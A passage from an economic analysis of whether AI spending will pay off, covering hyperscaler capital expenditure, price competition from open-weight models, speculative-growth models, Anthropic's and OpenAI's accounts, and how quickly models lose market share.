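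This comparison is crude, since both laboratories sell abroad and others sell AI too, but it suggests that helping with work is worth far less than doing it. The price may be rising. The two laboratories' revenue has grown about sixfold since then, and if the share of assisted tasks has only doubled, they now earn about seven cents per dollar of pay, still far below 50 cents. The benefits to buyers are also hard to find. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reports that Apollo's chief economist sees "no signs of AI boosting productivity growth".

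### The cost of waiting

A data center takes a year or two to build or reserve, so a company has to choose its capacity before it knows how many customers it will have. If the company builds too little, customers may choose a rival and stay with it, but if it builds too much, some of its chips sit idle and lose value until demand arrives.

Let *U* be the cost of building too little if demand turns out strong, and *O* the cost of building too much if it turns out weak. Building is the better choice when the probability of strong demand is greater than *O*/(*O* + *U*). If underbuilding would cost a company $60 billion and overbuilding $20 billion, it should build whenever it thinks strong demand is more than 25% likely, even if it thinks weak demand is more likely.

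Some companies seem to think that *U* is very large. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. To a company that believes this, falling behind could mean losing the whole business. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, made a calmer case in February when he announced the company's spending plans for 2026. He cited strong demand and said Amazon anticipated "strong long-term return on invested capital". He didn't say when the return would come, which is what critics of the timing complain about.

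Hyperscalers can absorb a good deal of overbuilding. Alphabet made $80 billion of operating profit in the first half of 2026, by Luu's figures, so Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus would cost it less than three weeks' profit. Hyperscalers can also stop a project partway. The IT equipment is most of the cost and goes in last, so a company that pulls out before ordering it still has most of its money, along with a site and a power supply that it can use later. But Alphabet's whole program for 2026, at about $200 billion, is more than a year's operating profit at the first-half rate, and the company couldn't easily absorb a mistake of that size.

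A laboratory has much less room for error. In February the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why he didn't buy more compute if he expected extremely capable AI so soon. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that if Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year from about $10 billion, it would reach $1 trillion in two years, and Anthropic could in theory order a similar amount of compute in advance. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company. If revenue grew fivefold a year, Anthropic would have $250 billion to pay a $1 trillion bill, and Amodei said it would go bankrupt.

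Anthropic has since made a smaller but still large bet. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of its roughly $900 billion in commitments by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is about $108 billion a year, more than the company's annualized revenue in October. If compute continued to take 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $197 billion a year, or 2.4 times the October level. That seems attainable given its record, and it requires far less growth than Amodei refused to bet on. His caution also led Anthropic to rent expensive compute at short notice in the third quarter.

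Even if every company weighs these risks correctly, together they can still build too much. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 result by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz on research races in which the winner takes nearly everything. Each firm invests as if it might capture an outsized share of the market, and their total investment exceeds what they would choose if they cooperated.

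Suppose five equally good companies compete for a market that will earn the winner $500 billion. Each has a one-in-five chance, so each can justify spending up to $100 billion, and together they can spend the entire $500 billion. If each believes its chance is two in five, together they can justify spending $1 trillion. At least three of the five must then be overconfident, but none can easily tell whether it is one of them. The cost of waiting explains well why companies are building, but it gives little reason to think their investors will profit as a group.

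### Working back from spending to beliefs

One can also treat the spending itself as evidence. Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people believe from what they do. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, use this approach to ask how productive AI must become for the spending to make sense.

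The estimate starts with the five big hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2022, before the boom, which was $155 billion, and assumes that this was just enough to replace equipment as it wore out. If the equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, the companies must have owned $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion of it.

The model then links productivity to investment. Output is *z*^(2/3) × *K*^(1/3), where *z* is productivity and *K* is the stock of capital, such as chips and buildings. A company keeps adding capital until the return on the last dollar just covers depreciation and the return investors require. The best amount of capital is therefore proportional to *z*, so a company whose productivity doubles will want twice as much capital.

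From 2024 to 2027, the five companies will spend a total of $2.452 trillion, counting forecasts for 2026 and the Wachters' own estimate of $1.09 trillion for 2027. If *m* is the factor by which productivity has risen, then

2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 0.75*m*).

The 0.25 covers a year's wear on the old stock, *m* − 1 is the expansion, and 0.75*m* covers three years of wear on the larger stock. Solving this gives *m* ≈ 2.7. If AI has made the sector less than 2.7 times as productive, the investment earns less than investors require.

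This number is fairly stable. The same formula gives 2.3 if equipment lasts six years instead of four, 3.0 if it lasts three years, and 2.4 if spending in 2027 only matches 2026. Under any of these assumptions, the companies are behaving as if AI has at least doubled their productivity.

The Wachters also look beyond 2027. They suppose that there is a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030:

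| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Added to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The Wachters assumed a 50% probability because it represents the greatest uncertainty, so the table shows what further jumps would mean but gives no evidence that they will happen.

For the years after 2030, the Wachters infer expected growth from share prices. In a standard formula, the dividend yield equals the return investors require minus the expected growth of dividends. The yield on large American shares was 1.06% in May, and the Wachters put the required return at about 8%, so investors seem to expect growth of about 7% a year after inflation. In their model, that implies a 4% chance each year of another jump. Share buybacks could account for part of the 7%, because they spread the same profits over fewer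 shares. The growth estimate also moves one for one with the assumed return, so a required return of 6% would imply growth of about 5%.

The Wachters put the AI sector's output after 2027 at $2.34 trillion a year, which is close to the usual estimates of required revenue. Optimists shouldn't treat this as independent support, because it comes from much the same spending figures, together with the assumption that the spending won't lose money. In effect, the method treats the required revenue as what managers expect to earn. The Wachters say themselves that it identifies the productivity gain managers think has occurred and can't establish that the managers are right.

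The estimate may not measure that belief well if companies are racing. The Wachters test this by treating each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, and they still get increases from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. But a company that expects to take its rivals' customers would also want much more equipment, without any general rise in productivity. As in the example above, a company that fears being left behind can build even when it thinks strong demand is only 30% likely. The Wachters point out that caution or monopoly power could bias the estimate the other way, by making companies invest less than their beliefs would justify.

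Managers and investors can also be wrong together, as telecommunications companies were in the late 1990s when they laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers turned out to need. The five companies' shared decision to spend is weaker evidence than five independent judgments would be, because they watch each other closely and several of them depend on the same two laboratories for future sales. The Wachters find the boom in investment data but "not yet in productivity data", and they write that if it never appears there, the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

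## The case that AI succeeds and its investors lose

Optimists and critics of the timing both assume that if AI does valuable work, the companies that build it will eventually collect a good share of the value. People who hold the third view doubt this because they expect competition to push the price of AI down toward the cost of running it.

Suppose a job is worth $100 to a company, and an AI can do it at a running cost of $2. A laboratory with no rivals might charge $60, which leaves it $58 for research, training and profit. If five laboratories can do the job equally well, each can win business by undercutting the others, and the price may end up at $3. AI creates $98 of value in both cases, but in the second the laboratory that does the job gets only $1 of it.

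In June 2026 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a longtime skeptic of the AI boom, compared AI companies to airlines. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that the companies are all building more or less the same product, so they fight price wars while their costs stay high. Like airlines, they also depend on equipment that other companies make. Marcus believes that today's models make too many errors to justify the investment, but his comparison doesn't depend on that, because air travel works very well and airlines still struggle to make money.

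The economics writer Noah Smith had used the same comparison six months earlier. *The AI bust scenario that no one is talking about* (Smith, 2025) contrasts it with a "Railroad Scenario", in which debts come due before the benefits arrive. Investors who can afford to wait survive the Railroad Scenario, but waiting doesn't help if margins stay thin forever.

The economist DeLong (2025), who republished Smith's essay with his own introduction, thinks the airline outcome is most likely. Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft have large profits to protect, and he expects them to give away good-enough substitutes rather than let a laboratory take over search, shopping or office software. Meta may already be doing something similar. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) reports that Meta prices its Muse Spark model near or below cost.

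### How close the rivals are

Prices fall this far only if customers regard the products as interchangeable. On the Arena leaderboard, people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and the leaderboard converts the votes into Elo ratings. A model *d* points ahead should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its comparisons. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic 1,503 points in March, OpenAI 1,481 and the Chinese company DeepSeek 1,424. Voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time, and to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. These votes are a poor test of how models handle long, difficult jobs, where the gaps may be wider.

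DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning that it publishes their parameters and anyone with the hardware can run them. Several companies can therefore sell access to the same model and compete on price. AI companies usually bill by the token, a fragment of a word. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* compares DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million tokens of output, with Claude Opus 4.8, at $25. The DeepSeek model is less capable, but it is good enough for many jobs. AT&T has found that open models are generally six to 10 months behind the frontier and catching up, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source*.

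Switching is also easy. Kharazian, in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, calls the cost of moving between Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools "minimal". Kharazian is the lead economist at Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending. Some companies now use routers, software that sends each request to a suitable model. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that a router cut AT&T's costs for some advanced tasks, such as coding, by as much as 56%, while quality fell by 2%.

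### The price of a given ability

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Epoch tracked the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks covering math, science and games (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

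The rate of decline depends on the test. Epoch found declines of 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on math. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found a 24.5-fold yearly decline on one set of math problems and a 3.2-fold decline on another.

The timing of the decline matters more to a laboratory than the average rate. Prices for a new level of performance fall by 66% a quarter at first, and by 32% a quarter two years later. An ability that costs $1 at launch costs 34 cents after three months and 12 cents after six. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium before competition and better technology remove it. That would help explain why most of Anthropic's revenue comes from its newest models.

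Not all of this decline hurts the laboratories. If a model costs a tenth as much to run, its owner can charge a tenth as much and keep the same percentage margin. Tabarrok (2026) concludes from Epoch's figures in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because the frontier laboratories' own models are getting cheaper too. Luna, for example, is an OpenAI model. Laboratories can compete on price, as he argues, but they then have to sell far more to bring in the same revenue.

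### When lower prices raise revenue

Revenue is price times quantity, so the effect of a price cut depends on how much more customers buy. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales volume rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε stays constant and the price falls by a factor of *f*, volume grows by a factor of *f*^ε and revenue changes by a factor of *f*^(ε − 1). For a 13-fold fall in price:

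| Elasticity | Growth in use | Revenue compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6-fold | 28% |
| 0.8 | 7.8-fold | 60% |
| 1.0 | 13-fold | 100% |
| 1.2 | 22-fold | 167% |
| 1.5 | 47-fold | 361% |

When a price falls, revenue rises if the price elasticity of demand is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and of its mid-tier Terra by 20%, according to The Standard's *OpenAI slashes prices of smaller models amid rising AI spending scrutiny*. To earn the same revenue from each model, OpenAI had to sell five times as many Luna tokens and 1.25 times as many Terra tokens.

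So far, use has grown fast enough to outweigh falling prices. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue has risen steeply even though any given ability keeps getting cheaper, partly because customers also move to better models and give them bigger jobs, which a simple elasticity leaves out. The dating app Tinder expected in January to spend about $1 million on AI this year, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese-language article. Its chief technology officer doesn't want another tenfold rise. He thinks frontier models are already good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks, so the company has less reason to pay for better ones.

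Profit can fall while revenue rises. Suppose a laboratory sells 100 tasks at $1 each, and each costs 40 cents to run, for a profit of $60. Competition then cuts the price to 10 cents, the running cost falls to 9 cents, and sales grow to 3,000 tasks. Revenue triples to $300, but profit halves to $30. The third view could therefore be right even if AI sales grow very fast.

### How many customers have switched

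The shift toward open models is largest on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose among many models. Open models accounted for 58% of its American use in August 2026, up from 10% a year earlier (Tan, 2026, *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*). Ramp's data show a much smaller shift. In July, 6.1% of businesses that spend on AI paid for platforms offering open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*).

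The two figures measure different things. OpenRouter attracts people who are shopping around, especially independent developers, and its 58% is a share of use, not spending. If open models cost 60% to 90% less than closed ones, 58% of use is 12% to 36% of spending. Ramp counts businesses, so a company that moves half its work to an open model but keeps its Claude subscription still counts as an Anthropic customer. Ramp's data probably give a better picture of ordinary companies, but they wouldn't show much of the kind of switching AT&T is doing.

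AT&T raised open models' share of its AI use from 20% in May to 40% by early September, and says it is saving up to 80% on AI costs compared with earlier in the year. It processes about 45 billion tokens a day, so a $1 cut in the price per million tokens would save it about $16 million a year. Thomson Reuters has moved document-review work from Claude to a model it built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The legal software company Harvey, whose investors include OpenAI, built its latest model on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found that open-weight models were still "far from the norm" in businesses in August.

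Distrust of Chinese companies also slows the shift. AT&T doesn't use Chinese models, and Airbnb told CNBC that its use of them is "limited". That distrust only partly protects American laboratories, because Google, Meta and Nvidia also publish open models, and AT&T uses models from all three.

Anthropic has kept gaining customers. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts the share of businesses paying the company at 43.8% in August, up slightly from July. Anthropic's revenue was still rising in October, so if customers are leaving for open models, it has replaced them easily. OpenAI's autumn stall fits the third view better, though a weak model release probably explains part of it.

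### What customers will pay extra for

Supporters of the laboratories reply that the cheapest model often costs more per finished job than a pricier one. PitchBook estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 finishes a typical business task for about $2.56, while the cheapest model it tested costs about $5.83, counting the human time spent on failures. The result depends heavily on what a failure costs. If a cheaper model saves $1 a task but fails on five more tasks in every hundred, it is a bad buy only when each failure costs more than $20. A startup founder quoted in WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* thinks the savings aren't worth two or three extra weeks of fixing mistakes, though they may well be for a company transcribing phone calls.

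There also seems to be a limit to what customers will pay. According to Nolan, Anthropic's Fable 5 was probably the most capable model on the market in the summer, at about twice the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It accounted for only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. Kharazian concludes that Fable 5's price had reached the market's ceiling. But the other 89% of that spending went to Anthropic's less expensive models, which still cost far more than DeepSeek's, so evidently many businesses will pay some premium.

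Recent AI model prices have moved in both directions. Tunguz, in *AI model inflation*, found that Google had raised the price of all its models and that OpenAI's flagship had become more expensive again after a period of cuts. He links the increases to tight cash and a need for better margins. By August, prices were falling. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI attributed its July cuts to greater efficiency, so they may not have reduced its margins.

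Another reply is that products and data will make customers loyal. A company that has built its work around Claude Code, for example, has some reason to stay, but the evidence for such loyalty is thin. Kharazian (2026) found in February that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share a year earlier. These businesses may want different tools for different teams, or they may be testing a second supplier before choosing one. Data can also help customers rely less on the laboratories. Thomson Reuters specialized an open model for its own work, and any company with valuable data can try the same.

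The cost of competing at the frontier may be a better defense. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Very few companies can afford this, and an industry with few sellers can often keep prices up. But some of these companies are much richer than Anthropic. MBI Deep Dives' *The Long-term Reality of Hyperscalers* argues that a company like Alphabet can use profits from its other businesses to keep AI prices low, which would leave the laboratories less money to train their next models.

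A company that doesn't try to lead can also spend far less. According to a report that Nolan cites, DeepSeek lost about $106 million on revenue of about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026. Its gross margin on selling model access was 83%, so its low prices apparently more than cover the cost of running the models. DeepSeek's small revenue also fits the third view. When a customer replaces Claude with a cheap open model, the customer keeps most of the money it used to spend.

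### What earlier booms left behind

Investors have lost money on useful infrastructure before. In 1873, American railroad loans failed and set off a banking crisis and a long depression. Smith points out that the rail network kept growing anyway, and that the Sears catalog, which eventually transformed retailing by shipping goods by rail, didn't start until 1888. Many of the railroads' financiers lost money, while merchants and shoppers benefited for decades. Smith blames the speed of the lending, so the example supports critics of the timing of AI investment at least as much as it supports the airline comparison.

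Electrification was slower. Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but American factories didn't get most of their mechanical power from electric motors until around 1920. Wang and Chen cite the economic historian Paul David's finding that gains from electricity came late because businesses had to reorganize to use it. Investors in power companies lost heavily when Samuel Insull's group of utilities collapsed in 1932, though its power stations kept running.

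WorldCom and Global Crossing borrowed heavily to build fiber networks during the telecom boom of the late 1990s, and both were bankrupt by the end of 2002. Their shareholders lost nearly everything, but other companies bought much of the fiber cheaply, and video streaming and other internet services used it over the next decade.

AI investment is larger relative to the economy than any of these. *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) cites estimates that investment averaged 1.1% of American GDP a year for electrification and 0.8% for telecom. Van Nieuwerburgh's September estimate for AI is 3.6%.

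Marcus disputes that AI infrastructure would outlast a bust, as the infrastructure in these stories did, because chips lose their value as better ones arrive. If strong demand arrived 15 years after a crash, as it did with the Sears catalog, the IT equipment that makes up most of a data center's cost would be long gone, and the buildings and power equipment would be near the end of their lives. AI is spreading much faster than electricity did, so the wait might be shorter, but even five years would use up most of a chip's useful life.

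### Valuations that depend on shared beliefs

Investors could also lose without a price war if enough of them stop expecting AI to pay. In May 2026, Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, published a model of "speculative growth" in which high valuations can be both reasonable and fragile.

The model starts with Tobin's *q*, the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it. If *q* is 1.5, investors value each $100 spent on new data centers at $150, so companies have a strong reason to build more. The capital stock grows at the rate ψ ln *q* − δ, where ψ measures how strongly investment responds to valuations and δ is the rate at which capital wears out.

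Building more capital normally lowers the return on it. Caballero argues that AI weakens this effect because AI capital can do workers' tasks, so adding it is like adding workers alongside the other machines. AI also shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income. As savings grow, investors accept a lower return. In the long run, the return they require is ρ/(1 + θ*W*), where *W* is the owners' wealth, ρ measures their impatience and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. With illustrative values of ρ = 9% and θ = 0.5, a rise in wealth from 1 to 4 would lower the required return from 6% to 3%. An asset that pays $6 a year forever would then be worth $200 instead of $100.

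These effects can give the economy two stable outcomes, one with little AI capital and one with a great deal. If investors become optimistic, share prices jump and companies build. AI takes over more tasks, its owners grow richer and save more, and the required return eventually falls far enough to justify the high prices. But if investors lose confidence partway, prices drop and companies stop replacing equipment as it wears out. The wealth that would have supported the high prices never builds up, so the pessimism also turns out to be justified. This can happen even if the technology is as good as before. The required return falls late in the process, so investors may have to stay confident for years.

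If AI is productive enough, only the high-investment outcome is possible. If borrowing becomes too expensive or equipment goes out of date too quickly, the high-investment outcome that optimists expect becomes impossible. Caballero calls his paper "a possibility argument" and doesn't claim that today's prices are justified. He assumes that AI's owners receive income that used to go to workers. If competition passed much of that income on to ordinary consumers, the extra saving that supports high valuations would be smaller.

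The short life of chips is another problem for the optimistic path. In the model, an asset that wears out at rate δ is worth its first year's income divided by the sum of the required return and δ. When δ is zero, cutting the required return from 6% to 3% doubles the asset's value. For chips that lose a quarter of their value each year, the same cut lowers the divisor from 31% to 28% and raises their value by only 11%.

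## Whether models earn back what they cost

An AI model can lose most of its market share within months of its release, whereas chips may lose a quarter of their value in a year. A laboratory has little time to recover the money it spent building a model. Investors have kept funding laboratories that lose money year after year. The usual justification is that each model makes money, and that the laboratory reports a loss only because it is already paying for a much larger successor.

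### How profitable models can add up to a loss

Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion in its first year developing model A. In the second year, A brings in $3 billion and costs $1 billion to run, leaving $2 billion, twice its development cost. But the laboratory also spends $4 billion that year developing model B, so it reports a loss. In the third year, B earns $8 billion after running costs, again twice its development cost, while the laboratory spends $16 billion on model C.

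| Year | Earned by the current model after running costs | Spent on the next model | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $1 billion (A) | –$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion (A) | $4 billion (B) | –$2 billion |
| 3 | $8 billion (B) | $16 billion (C) | –$8 billion |

Both models earned more than they cost to develop, yet the laboratory's yearly loss grew eightfold. If each model earns *m* times its development cost, and its successor costs *g* times as much to develop, the laboratory makes a profit only in years when *m* is greater than *g*. Here *m* is 2 and *g* is 4. If each model had cost only twice as much as the last, the laboratory would have broken even in years 2 and 3.

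### When growth stops

The result in the fourth year depends on why growth stops. If C does as well as A and B did, it earns $32 billion. The laboratory may then decide that another fourfold increase isn't worth it and spend only $16 billion on model D. That leaves a profit of $16 billion, more than all its earlier losses combined. Investors who accept the per-model argument are waiting for a year like this.

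Growth could also stop because customers don't want much more. Suppose C earns only $8 billion, the same as B. C then loses $8 billion, more than the $5 billion profit from A and B together. Even if the laboratory shuts down without starting on D, its investors are $3 billion worse off after four years. If it has already spent $64 billion on D, the loss for the fourth year alone is $56 billion.

C costs more than three times as much as A and B combined, so it has to earn back 69% of its cost for the series to break even. A record of profitable models is weak evidence that a laboratory will make money overall, because the newest and least tested model accounts for most of the investment.

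### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic doesn't publish profits for individual models, but its accounts allow a rough test. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic puts its third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier.

Parekh, Tully and Sacra's *Anthropic* includes figures from the prospectus that let us compare revenue with compute costs each quarter. Some entries below are differences between published totals, so they are approximate.

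| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.51 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.8 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.77 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.48 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $1.47 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
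| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

Anthropic's compute bill grew about tenfold over this period, while its revenue grew 45-fold. That trend broke in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs by $4.3 billion. Each extra dollar of revenue therefore came with about 80 cents of extra compute costs. Much of this was due to expensive short-term rentals. Nolan adds that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

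Whether Anthropic made a profit depends on which costs one counts. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but that $72.4 billion of this came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and the accounts treat that increase as a loss. No cash left the company, and this part of the loss has nothing to do with whether models pay for themselves.

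The operating loss, which leaves out such changes, was only $693 million. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted figure that excludes pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions, which turns the loss into a profit of $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue. Excluding the contributions is reasonable when judging models, but pay in shares is a real cost because it gives employees a part of the company that would otherwise belong to the existing owners.

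| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 10% | 15% |
| Operating result | –$0.7 billion | –$0.6 billion |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Cash from operations | $3.9 billion | $2.7 billion |

These results fit the per-model argument fairly well. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had $33.2 billion in sales and about $15.7 billion in costs other than compute. Serving customers took about 15% of revenue in the first half, and at that rate it would have cost $4.9 billion over the nine months. That leaves about $12.6 billion, enough to repay 1.7 times the roughly $7.4 billion cost of all the compute Anthropic used in 2025. But Anthropic also spent roughly $13.9 billion on compute for training and research over the same nine months, which resulted in an operating loss.

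This test makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should. Most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old, so the company must have done part of the work on them in 2026.

The accounts also show roughly how much Anthropic would lose if its revenue suddenly stopped growing. Its operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion. If revenue had stayed at the second quarter's $11.6 billion, the company would have lost around $5 billion in three months, even after saving the cost of serving the customers it didn't gain. It couldn't have cut its other expenses quickly, because it has already committed to paying $69.8 billion, mostly for compute, in the year from October 2026. Anthropic warns investors that "our losses will continue".

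### What OpenAI's losses add

OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the main numbers from OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion, or $1.60 per dollar of revenue.

Anthropic was doing no better in the first half of 2025, when it had an operating loss of $2.1 billion on revenue of $1.16 billion, or about $1.80 for each dollar of revenue. Investors comparing the two companies' losses then had little reason to expect that a year later one would be close to breaking even and the other far from it.

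OpenAI has grown a great deal since, but not enough to cover its spending. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier. Forlini cites a report that the company expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year. Its revenue for 2026 will be less than $50 billion, because it only reached that annualized rate in the autumn, so the cash burn would be at least 90 cents for each dollar of revenue. Cash burn can include equipment purchases, so it isn't the same as an operating loss, but Anthropic's cash flow was positive even after such purchases in the first half of the year.

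OpenAI's losses don't prove that its individual models lose money. In the example above, the laboratory lost $8 billion in its third year even though every finished model had earned twice what it cost. OpenAI also has more than a billion weekly users, and the cost of serving those who don't pay is largely separate from the cost of developing the next model. A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three more years at this rate.

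The contrast shows how much a laboratory's growth depends on whether its latest model beats its rivals'. OpenAI's stall and Anthropic's slower third quarter both came when their models compared poorly with rivals', and Mowshowitz expected Anthropic's growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Anthropic's good year is limited evidence about the industry because it won some of its customers from companies that are also spending heavily. Together, the two leading laboratories are still far from covering their costs.

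### How quickly a model loses its value

A finished model's answers are as good a year after release as they were on the first day, so it loses value only because customers find something better. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how fast models lose value, using weekly sales of 358 model versions on the OpenRouter marketplace from February 2024 to October 2026.

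The median frontier model version lost half its share of all paid revenue on the marketplace in 12 weeks, three-quarters in 20 weeks and 96% in a year. These periods start four weeks after launch, to give customers time to adopt the version. A version counts as frontier if it was among the most capable tenth of those on sale when it appeared.

Newer models from other developers took about four-fifths of the share that older models lost. Newer models from the same developer took between a tenth and a third, depending on the method, and price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of the loss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025. Four weeks after Anthropic released a successor, the model had lost three-quarters of that share, though rivals released comparable models in the same period.

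Models keep their share of traffic longer in some uses than in others. In programming, which makes up half of OpenRouter's classified traffic, a frontier version lost half its share in nine weeks. In role-play this took 29 weeks, and in translation its share did not measurably decline. Programmers probably switch fastest because a small improvement in a model can decide whether their code works.

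Developers keep old versions available long after most customers have left. The median version stays on sale for 16 months, but it has typically earned 88% of its lifetime revenue by the time its developer announces its retirement. Spreading a model's cost evenly over its time on sale would therefore overstate its profit in the first months and understate it in the last.

Market growth can make up for much of the revenue a model loses as its share falls. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end earned only 8% less than at the start. Zhang and colleagues calculate that it would have earned 67% to 78% less if the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue.

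OpenRouter's customers can easily switch models, while large companies with contracts are likely to be slower. But Anthropic's own customers also move quickly to new versions, and many evidently move to another Claude model. The company reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier. Anthropic can therefore keep customers even after the model that attracted them becomes obsolete.

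### Who stops improving

Zhang and colleagues explain the decline with a formula in which a version loses share at the yearly rate θ(1 − *s*)*g*. Here *g* is how fast competing models improve, *s* is the version's own market share and θ is how strongly customers respond to better models. They estimate θ at 2.74 and *g* at 1.03, and the typical frontier version's share is about 1.6%, so the rate is 2.78. At that rate, a version keeps about 6% of its original share after a year (e^(−2.78)). The decline they measured directly was slightly slower.

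With the same formula one can ask what happens if developers stop releasing better models:

| Who stops improving | Yearly rate of loss | Share kept after one year |
|---|---|---|
| One large developer, while rivals continue | 2.07 | 13% |
| All developers of closed models, while open-weight models continue | 0.53 | 59% |

A laboratory that cut its research to collect profits from its existing models would lose most of its business within a year if its rivals continued theirs, which is why no laboratory wants to slow down first. If they all slowed down together, each model would have much longer to earn back its cost. The argument that individual models earn back their cost is therefore more convincing for an industry that slows down as a whole than for one company that falls behind.

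The formula assumes that customers would respond to an industry-wide pause as they do to ordinary releases. Nobody has observed such a pause, so the 59% is much less certain than the decline of individual versions.

### How much a version can repay

Zhang and colleagues also calculate the present value of a frontier version's future revenue, using a 10% discount rate, and express it as a multiple of the version's annualized revenue four weeks after launch. The table applies these multiples to a version with annualized revenue of $10 billion at that point, assuming the laboratory keeps 60% of revenue after running costs.

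| Growth of the whole market in a year | Multiple | Lifetime revenue | Left to repay development |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 2.7-fold | 0.53 | $5.3 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 4.5-fold | 0.65 | $6.5 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 12.5-fold, as on OpenRouter | 1.20 | $12.0 billion | $7.2 billion |

Annualized revenue overstates a new model's value because few models keep their sales for a year. A model with $10 billion in annualized revenue will probably bring in only $5 billion to $7 billion over its life if the market grows about as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has.

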